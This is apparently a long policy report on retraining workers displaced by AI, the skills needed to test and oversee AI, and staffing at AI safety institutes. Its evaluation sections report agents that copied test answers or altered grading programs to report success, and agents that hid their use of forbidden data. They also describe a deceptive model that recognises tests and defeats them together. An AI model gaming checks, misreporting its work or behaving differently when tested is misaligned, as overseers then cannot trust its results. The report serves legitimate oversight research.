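Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and the economist Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomised American studies. On average, offering someone a place costs about $13,000, and it raises their earnings by about $1,000 a year and their chance of being in work by two to three percentage points. Workshift, a news site about job training, gives slightly lower figures from the same review, $800 a year and about two points. Roodman and Massenkoff think the programmes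 roughly break even, because the government gets back more than half the cost in higher taxes and lower benefits. Most people in these studies were young or on low incomes, and the average course took six months.

These gains are worth having but small compared with a large loss of jobs. If the government spent all of the $1.096 billion for laid-off workers on training places at $13,000 each, it could offer about 84,000 places. An employment gain of two to three percentage points would then put roughly 1,700 to 2,500 more people in work. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The $95.5 million in new grants would buy about 7,300 places and put perhaps 150 to 220 more people in work, though these grants might do better because they require close ties with employers.

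Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products may take people's jobs, but the review concludes that existing retraining programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

### Why some programmes do much better

Some sector programmes have produced much larger gains. Such programmes prepare people for particular jobs in one industry that is hiring locally, and employers help decide what to teach. The programmes also screen applicants, coach them and help them find work. J-PAL (2022), a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reviewed four trials covering nine of these programmes.

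| Trial | Participants | People in the trial | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults in three cities | 1,286 | 18 per cent higher over two years |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults, through four training providers | 2,564 | 14 per cent higher in the second year |
| Year Up | Adults aged 18 to 24 in several cities | 2,544 | About $7,000 higher in the third year |
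| Project QUEST | Adults in San Antonio training for health care jobs | 410 | About $5,000 higher in the ninth year |

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent across these trials. Its analysis of WorkAdvance found that trainees earned more because they got into better-paid occupations and industries, rather than mainly because they found any job sooner. This suggests why the choice of industry matters so much. Per Scholas, an experienced WorkAdvance provider that trains people for IT support jobs in New York, raised second-year earnings by about a quarter, while another provider had almost no effect.

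Screening is part of the explanation, but the results are still valid. Suppose 500 people apply and 100 pass the screening. The researchers offer places to 50 of them and compare them with the other 50, who are just as employable, so the difference between the groups is an effect of the programme. But nobody knows what the programme would have done for the 400 people it turned away. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a left-leaning think tank, argues that the screening, the narrow choice of jobs and the matching with employers may matter as much as the lessons, and that the existing trials cannot separate their effects.

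Not everyone accepts that the evidence is strong. The What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education research for the federal government, found only one or two positive effects each for Year Up and Project QUEST, and zero or negative effects on most other measures. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that the clearinghouse left out recent reports with better long-term results and applied its rules too mechanically. Project QUEST's trial was small, so its exact effect is uncertain, but the four trials together make it unlikely that the gains are due to chance.

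Expanding these programmes is harder. Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to copy the successful ones had often failed, partly because it takes years to build relationships with employers and learn which skills they will need locally. A trial also cannot show whether trainees took jobs that other people would have got. This displacement hardly matters when a programme trains a few hundred IT support workers in New York, but it could matter with a hundred thousand. If local employers need 500 new technicians a year, training 2,000 produces a glut like the one physicists faced around 1970.

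Sector programmes also suit low-paid workers better than people who lose well-paid jobs. A cashier who earns $22,000 can gain a lot from a six-month course that leads to a $40,000 job. An accountant who loses a $90,000 job to AI would take a large pay cut in that $40,000 job, and might need years of study to recover the old salary.

### Should people retrain for AI work?

Longer study can help some unemployed people. Leung and Pei (2023) compared unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in colleges or technical courses with similar people who did not. Three to four years later, those who had enrolled earned about 6 per cent more. This was not a randomised trial, so unrecorded differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

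The most relevant study of AI-exposed workers, by Karen Ni of Harvard University and her colleagues, compares people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only help looking for work. The Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) reports that training benefited even people from occupations at high risk from AI, though they gained about a quarter less than people from less exposed occupations. People who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. The study covers courses from 2012 to 2023, mostly before employers could have wanted the AI skills that governments now promote, but it is still a reason for caution about steering people who have lost their jobs into "AI careers".

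Oduro and Akanegbu describe a related problem in *(404) Job Not Found* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society. Workers in several cities, many of them disadvantaged, take online AI courses and bootcamps to get into the industry and then find short-term, badly paid work. Many others cannot finish a course because of work and family responsibilities.

### The case for and against AI literacy

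The best argument for broad AI literacy training is that it costs little. Someone who earns $25 an hour and takes the Labor Department's course gives up about $29 worth of time, so little is lost if the course turns out to be useless. Such courses can also reach millions of people at once, and the skills are not tied to one occupation. They may also help people outside work, such as by recognising a fake video or deciding when to trust medical advice from a chatbot. Governments can justify teaching skills for everyday life without forecasting jobs, as they can with computing in schools.

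The main argument against this training is that AI tools change quickly, so a course on how to instruct AI could go out of date as fast as the job of prompt engineer did. In *Preparing workers for AI*, the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, reports that AI is already advancing faster than organisations can prepare their workers.

Some of the five topics in the American framework will probably stay useful longer than others. Advice on wording instructions will probably become outdated first. Checking the output should remain useful for longer, but it depends mainly on knowing the subject. A payroll clerk will notice that an AI has used last year's tax threshold only if the clerk knows this year's. People can learn from a 70-minute course that they should check the output, but they can't gain the subject knowledge they need to do it.

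General advice can also be hard to act on. The Cato Institute's *We’ve Been ‘Preparing’ for the Future Since 1991–It Hasn’t Worked* (2026) quotes a 1991 Labor Department report that said employers wanted "adaptability and the ability to learn and work in teams". That description still applies, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to teach.

None of the trials described here tested an AI literacy course, so the effect of these courses on pay is unknown. On this evidence, a short course is worth offering as public information if someone updates it every year or so, but it is a poor substitute for retraining. Even if ten million people take one, a government should not conclude that they are ready for new jobs.

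### Old mistakes and new ones

Few of the new programmes depend on a projected shortage of a particular kind of worker, so governments have avoided the worst feature of the 675,000 forecast. Most programmes also avoid long courses, so the training lag is short. The exceptions are the EU's target for computing specialists and the American effort to train people to build AI infrastructure, where apprenticeships take years and may outlast the construction. In an earlier round of the Labor Department's industry training grants, 4 of the 14 recipients included AI-related sectors in their plans.

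Governments are repeating two old mistakes. The first is trusting organisations that stand to gain from their own advice. AI companies help to write the lessons, supply the courses and provide the data on how much training people need. The second is training people without asking whether there will be jobs for them. According to an update by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, reported by Workshift in August 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. The gap was 13 per cent a year earlier.

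Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, suggests in a paper covered by Workshift that governments should first find out why young people cannot get hired. They may lack skills, or have them but not know where the jobs are. There may be too few entry-level jobs, or young workers may cost more than they produce at first. Training solves only a lack of skills. If there are too few jobs, a course mostly changes who gets them. France paid employers large subsidies for each apprentice and more than doubled the number of apprentices to a million in five years. This increased the number of posts as well as trained people, though the government probably also paid for some apprentices whom employers would have taken on anyway.

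A government could also give money to people who lose their jobs to AI while they look for work or retrain. The United States has tried this since the 1960s for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) found that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. A version for AI would be harder to run, because it is often unclear whether AI caused a layoff. The new American grants avoid this problem by accepting any worker who meets the ordinary definition of a laid-off worker.

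The 2026 assessments mostly favour trying policies on a limited scale. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that AI will affect jobs unevenly and recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. Roodman and Massenkoff propose quickly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. The new American grants only partly follow this approach. Per Scholas, which has some of the best trial results, received $2.7 million, less than 3 per cent of the total. Grantees must document and share what they learn, but unless they compare participants with similar people who did not take part, nobody will know how many would have found work without the training.

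## What skills does testing and overseeing AI require, and how long do they last?

Governments could train people to test and oversee AI, not only to use it. The work consists of several jobs that require different knowledge. Testers decide what to measure, build the test, get the AI system to show its full ability and work out whether the result could be due to chance. Some tests need an expert in biology or computer security. Other people study a model's internal computations, judge a company's argument that its system is safe, investigate failures or supervise systems in daily use. AI already does part of this work.

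### Deciding what to measure and building the test

An evaluator has to turn a vague question, such as whether AI can do scientific research, into tasks that someone can grade. This means choosing tasks that represent that ability, finding source material, writing the grading rules and checking that a model cannot pass by taking a shortcut.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, a model that works through many steps using tools, build tests of AI research ability. The agent revised each test over ten rounds, using other models' scores and criticism from AI reviewers. On the best test the agent built alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test was too easy to tell strong models apart. People then gave the agent directions for a test of whether scientists' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version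 built from one sentence of direction and 66 on the version built from a detailed specification and a chosen list of sources. Detailed direction helped less on a test about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where Opus 5 still scored 84.

This is limited evidence, because the agent worked entirely alone in only one run and each test had just ten tasks. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. The AI reviewers also helped by finding that the files in one test gave away the answers, and that two tasks in another were famous programming errors that models had probably memorised.

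People who build tests for a living report something similar. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a May 2026 interview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the engineer Tom Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks the bottleneck in their test of unsolved mathematics is coming up with ideas for problems, which AI does less well.

### Running the test and reading the results

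A model can fail a test it is able to pass. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable instructions, tools and time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because the models sometimes refused to continue. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation changed the results on some tasks much more than switching model versions did. Buntz (2026) reported in R&D World that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got 62.7 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup but nearly 100 per cent with a custom one.

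Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, takes programming skill and familiarity with how current models behave, and evaluators have to relearn much of this with each new model. AI agents can try many setups with little effort, but someone still has to decide when to stop, because a failed test never proves that the model lacks the ability being tested.

Evaluators need statistics mainly to avoid reading too much into small differences. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. One of them, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, solved 21 with web access and 26 without. This gap doesn't show that web access made GLM worse, because the researchers ran each agent only once and some of the problems were linked, so one early sign error spoiled several later answers.

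Picking the best of many results can also be misleading. Suppose 150 training methods are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top-scoring method will typically look about 5 points better than it is.

AI can already check statistics competently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and human reviewers agreed on 86 per cent. A third check of the disagreements found that both the AI and the humans had made mistakes.

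### Knowledge of the subject

Evaluators who test AI for dangerous abilities need to know the field. Biology evaluators must judge whether an answer would help someone in a real laboratory, and security evaluators must tell whether a model has found a flaw or reproduced one from its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software. Because the model's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI also used two new tests.

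A typical physics problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but the experts who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. Experts can therefore no longer assume that their own answers are correct when marking a model's. The researchers looked again where Astra disagreed with the experts, so they may have missed mistakes that both made.

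Chandra and colleagues think agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler but equally good one when they get stuck, though they admit they cannot quantify this impression. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tested agents on whole research projects, found that some of Astra's failures came from a lack of expert intuition. In one case, Astra analysed the sources of error in an experiment without considering that highly excited atoms decay. The AI graders sometimes marked correct work as wrong.

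### Model internals, safety cases and incidents

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, need mathematics, programming and experimental skill. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), AI agents can now choose and run many of the field's tools. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents looked for features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. The best agents scored 93 at finding features that respond to the right texts, against 99 for human experts. They scored 31, against the experts' 58, at using a feature to change what the model writes. Success at this second task is stronger evidence that the explanation of the feature is correct.

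Researchers often judge an agent's explanation of a model by comparing it with one that people have already worked out, but a new model has no such explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) made this comparison using six published analyses.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that safety cases are hard to judge partly because separate pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a deceptive model 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each test's failures happen because the model recognises that it is being tested, and this defeats all the tests at once,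 all three miss it at least 5 per cent of the time. Adding more tests with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce more and more of the evidence while people, at least early on, decide whether it is enough. They think mistakes in AI-written research will be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training rewards work that looks right to reviewers.

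Investigating an incident means reconstructing what a system did, usually from its logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes agents that found a test's answers online and copied them, and others that altered the grading program to report success. Their scores alone would have looked excellent. AI can read far more logs than people can, but it may not recognise what they show. Li and colleagues tested whether research agents can locate cheating in other agents' work, and current agents did not do well enough.

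### How quickly a test wears out

A test saturates when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so it can no longer show whether the next model is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which works out as 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

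The test also changed during those 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These corrections explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been unsolvable as written, a score of 5 per cent on all 50 would have been only about 8 per cent on the other 31.

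Anson Ho, who hosted the Epoch interview, estimates that most tests saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish has also saturated. Adamczewski spent months on a test in which AI has to rebuild existing programs, and models had mastered many of its early tasks before he published it. Skills lose value much more slowly across the graduate job market. Someone who began a four-year degree in September 2025 to learn to write questions like those in Tier 4 would have been starting the second year when Astra saturated it.

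People who build AI tests have kept some of their skills. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham writes that the old recipe of text-only, easily graded questions that human experts could answer within hours is obsolete. He suggests dropping at least one of these features, for example by using problems that no human has solved. Four months later, he and Adamczewski announced a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, and models must prove or disprove each one. People who had worked on the old tests could build the new one, but they needed a specialist who knew which unsolved problems mattered.

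### How well people catch AI's mistakes

Supervising an AI system in use often means checking its work, and people have long been unreliable at this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and checked other information less when the automation was present. This tendency is called automation bias. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

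Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden mistake in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first round of three tasks and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed.

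Knowledge of programming helped people fix hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Both findings fit the idea that people catch errors mainly by knowing the subject. A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

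Reviewers in other fields also miss most errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of physicians. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gave a similar task to AI systems. The table compares their results with those of two human peer review trials described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

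| Source | Reviewers | What they checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EduPanel* | Teaching experts | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44 per cent |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Physicians | AI-drafted messages to patients | A quarter to a third |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | 203 peer reviewers | Work with ten major errors | About a third |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | 522 peer reviewers | Work with nine major errors | 29 per cent |
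| Litvak | Single AI systems | Psychology papers with 100 errors | 30 to 71 per cent |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some errors are easier to find than others, and Litvak did not count false alarms. In the trial with 522 reviewers, short training courses produced only modest improvements, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train overseers in a few days.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind use artificial tasks, and little is known about how people oversee AI in their normal work. Experts may notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* they agreed less with the wrong AI ratings than with the correct ones, but changed their own ratings in only about a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewing finished work is not enough when an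 agent can take costly or irreversible actions along the way, so someone has to supervise it while it works.

One response is to test the supervisors too. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that companies must check. A hospital or bank could check its own reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

### Checking with AI's help

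People can also check better with help from another AI system. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, which cut their error rate from roughly 12 to 6 per cent, and they took over 25 per cent less time. The assistant worked on well-defined legal requirements, such as whether the address matched, and checking these is much easier than judging whether a powerful model is safe.

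For harder questions, some researchers propose debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When groups voted, with some votes weighted more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

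These are real gains, but guessing would have been right half the time. In one set of experiments, weaker AI models acting as judges were right about 85 per cent of the time before any debate. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79 per cent, although the second change could be due to chance. The human and AI results can't be compared directly, because the researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

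### AI that does safety research

Much AI safety research involves proposing a training method, running the experiment and seeing whether a score improves. AI can now do this very well when the score is clear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. It reports that in seven days, two Anthropic researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost to the weak teacher. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent after five more days, for about $18,000.

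The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes AI agents that improved a score on small models. Someone had to check whether the improvement held elsewhere, and according to the headline, it did not carry over to production. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in this research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good tests.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. The task was to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small models without making them less capable. On all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, because each person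 had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not lead to better results. But people had still chosen the tests, and when agents improved a model on only one test, the gains did not generalise. The researchers also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had used forbidden data.

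### Will people still do the checking?

One view is that checking AI's work will become the scarce human skill. If an agent can produce research for $4 an hour, there will be far more of it to check, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Checking cannot rely on trial and error, because a company that wrongly declares a dangerous system safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which several methods of supervising a stronger AI system, including debate, worked less often as the gap in ability grew.

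The opposing view is that AI will take over checking too, since people are not very good at it. The best single AI system in Litvak's study caught 71 of 100 errors, a higher share than any group of human reviewers in the table. Together, the systems caught 93, because they missed different errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) collected 5,834 survey responses at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI reviewers struggled to identify which problems mattered most. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers found several that misquoted or invented passages.

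AI will probably take over most checking that has a clear right answer. The evidence for this is already good in mathematics, physics calculations and ordinary code. The evidence is weaker that AI will take over deciding what would count as good evidence or noticing that something is missing. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions, which the researcher had created by deleting information from a paper. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either.

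Even an excellent AI checker may not be independent. If an AI company uses its own model to check its own product, the two may share the same faults, and the company gains from a favourable result. An outside body can choose different tools and withhold some of the questions. For example, OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch withheld the other 20, which allowed outsiders to check whether prior access explained the results. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among those withheld, so prior access cannot explain most of its success.

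### Which skills are likely to last?

| Skill | Likely life | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a particular test suite | Months to about two years | Strong, since many tests have saturated |
| Using a particular AI tool or setup | Probably a year or two | Moderate. Setups change with each model, and experience with AI agents did not help programmers find mistakes |
| Writing hard questions with short, known answers | Already losing value | Strong in mathematics and physics |
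| Running experiments to raise a clear score | Already losing value | Fairly strong, but mostly from small models |
| Experimental design, including choosing what to measure | Longer | Moderate. Human direction helped in one study, whose authors expect this to change |
| Statistics | Longer for judgement than for calculation | Weak. The principles are stable, but AI can already apply many of them |
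| Judgement within a subject | Longer | Moderate. Better programmers caught more mistakes, but AI is improving quickly in every subject |
| Independence from the AI developer | Longest | Strong as an argument, though no experiment has tested it |

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays them and what access they have, so a course cannot teach it. But evaluators can learn practices that support it, such as keeping test questions secret and publishing results that a funder may dislike.

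The top half of the table is based on many measurements of AI. The bottom half relies more on what AI could not yet do in 2026, and such gaps have often closed quickly. None of the experiments followed evaluators over several years to see which of their skills stayed useful. A school-leaver who starts a statistics degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, about five years after most of these studies. By then AI may design experiments as well as people do, but that graduate could still work in many other fields.

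## Is there a shortage of people who can test, oversee and make safe advanced AI?

So few people work full-time on testing AI and making it safe that a change of a few hundred jobs could turn a shortage into a surplus. The best-known count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the field has about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in other work, such as policy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

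The analyst lists organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many people at each do that work, and adds them up. This misses anyone whose employer isn't on the list, and after the 2025 count appeared, a reader named several organisations the analyst had never come across. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-written guide, notes that the technical figure covers 68 organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, while 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets "several thousand people" by including staff at large AI companies and universities. Neither figure includes radiologists and benefits officers who oversee AI as part of their jobs.

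The growth since 2022 is also uncertain. According to Longterm Wiki, another machine-written site, the 2025 analysis found that the number of non-technical workers had grown by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been about 230 of them in 2022, so the earlier estimate of 100 was probably too low.

### Are there posts that nobody can fill?

If there were a shortage in the employers' sense, posts would stay empty at the current wage. Few figures exist on applicants per post in this field, so the best evidence is hiring at public institutes, which varies a good deal from one institute to another.

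Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded. The science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years, to maintain its current work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over the three financial years to March 2030, that would raise its yearly budget to £100 million.

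The AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and more than 100 technical staff a month later by its own count. In late November it was advertising no technical jobs, though the new money may change this within months. The institute may have had far more work than its staff could do, but it had no technical shortage in the employers' sense.

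The American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed the center from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing. A $10 million loan spread over two years has helped for now.

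*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut the total laboratory budget of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 14 per cent.

In March 2026 the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). It has since had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the White House was planning to take on three of the centre's senior officials, according to the news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI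 testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

The European Union's AI Office is the clearest case of a post staying empty. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still vacant in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The rules the adviser was meant to help enforce applied from August 2025, so Hal Salzman's explanation for slow hiring, that employers under no pressure can wait for an exceptional candidate, does not fit well here. Either no applicant was good enough at the salary offered, or the hiring procedure was very slow.

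Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. In 2026 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office therefore probably grew by less than half the planned number, though it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from failed recruitment and how much from people leaving. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units that enforce the rules on advanced models at 71 people in August 2026, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

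The terms probably put off experienced people. The call for applicants by the European Commission (2026) offers a one-year contract that can be extended to six years in total. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes six stages of selection, including a take-home exercise. The successful candidate then needs a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the country. Other posts at the institute have lighter requirements, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work.

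### What does pay show?

Nobody can yet run Blank and Stigler's pay test properly for AI evaluators, since no public pay series separates them from other AI researchers.

The pay gap between employers is easier to see. Most of the British institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top rate combines a civil service salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles the government's normal pay for this work. But £145,000 is about $195,000, and The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth several million dollars at AI companies. American government scientists have a similar ceiling. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would need special pay rules.

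Independence can also be expensive. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

Pay on this scale suggests a real shortage of the best AI researchers, but companies want most of them for building more capable models. It is much weaker evidence about the market for someone who has just finished a course in AI evaluation. Government pay also adjusts slowly, and in the dynamic shortage model this keeps posts empty for longer. Higher government salaries would help an institute fill its posts, but some of its hires would come from company safety teams, and the field as a whole would gain little from those moves.

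### Too few for what goal?

Most public warnings about too few safety researchers are about a social goal. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, an interviewee who was not speaking for the AI Security Institute, calls for faster growth in the field and in government because "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening".

Campaigners often support this claim with a ratio of people who make AI more capable to people who make it safe. Nobody has counted the first group as carefully as the 2025 analysis counted the second. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people each, and the total depends on whether it includes those who sell the product or run the data centres. If 20,000 people worldwide do research and engineering that makes AI more capable, the ratio is about 33 to one with 600 safety researchers, and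 about seven to one with 3,000, a broad count that includes company and university staff. Some people also belong in both groups, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Even an accurate ratio would not show how many safety researchers are needed, just as the Soviet graduate ratio did not show how many physicists were needed. A nuclear power station, for example, takes thousands of people to build and far fewer to inspect.

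A better method is to list an institute's tasks and estimate the staff each one needs. IFP did this for the American centre, using the tasks that the government's 2025 action plan had given it. It estimated that a limited centre, which ran basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all the tasks would cost $84 million. About $52 million of the larger sum would pay for roughly 150 technical and policy staff at $350,000 each.

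IFP assumes that the tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre could move engineers to other work after the first wave. Most AI tests have lasted between a few months and two years. If the centre had to replace its tests that often, it would need the engineers permanently.

The target also depends on who sets it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its budget as Britain does. The $28 million request is slightly more than IFP's limited centre would cost, but about a thirtieth of $850 million.

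### How the new laws create jobs

Laws can create paid work that serves a social goal such as AI safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage serious risks (Cooley, 2026) and to report incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect at the start of 2027. Companies can meet these duties with their own staff, so the laws create demand for workers mainly inside the companies.

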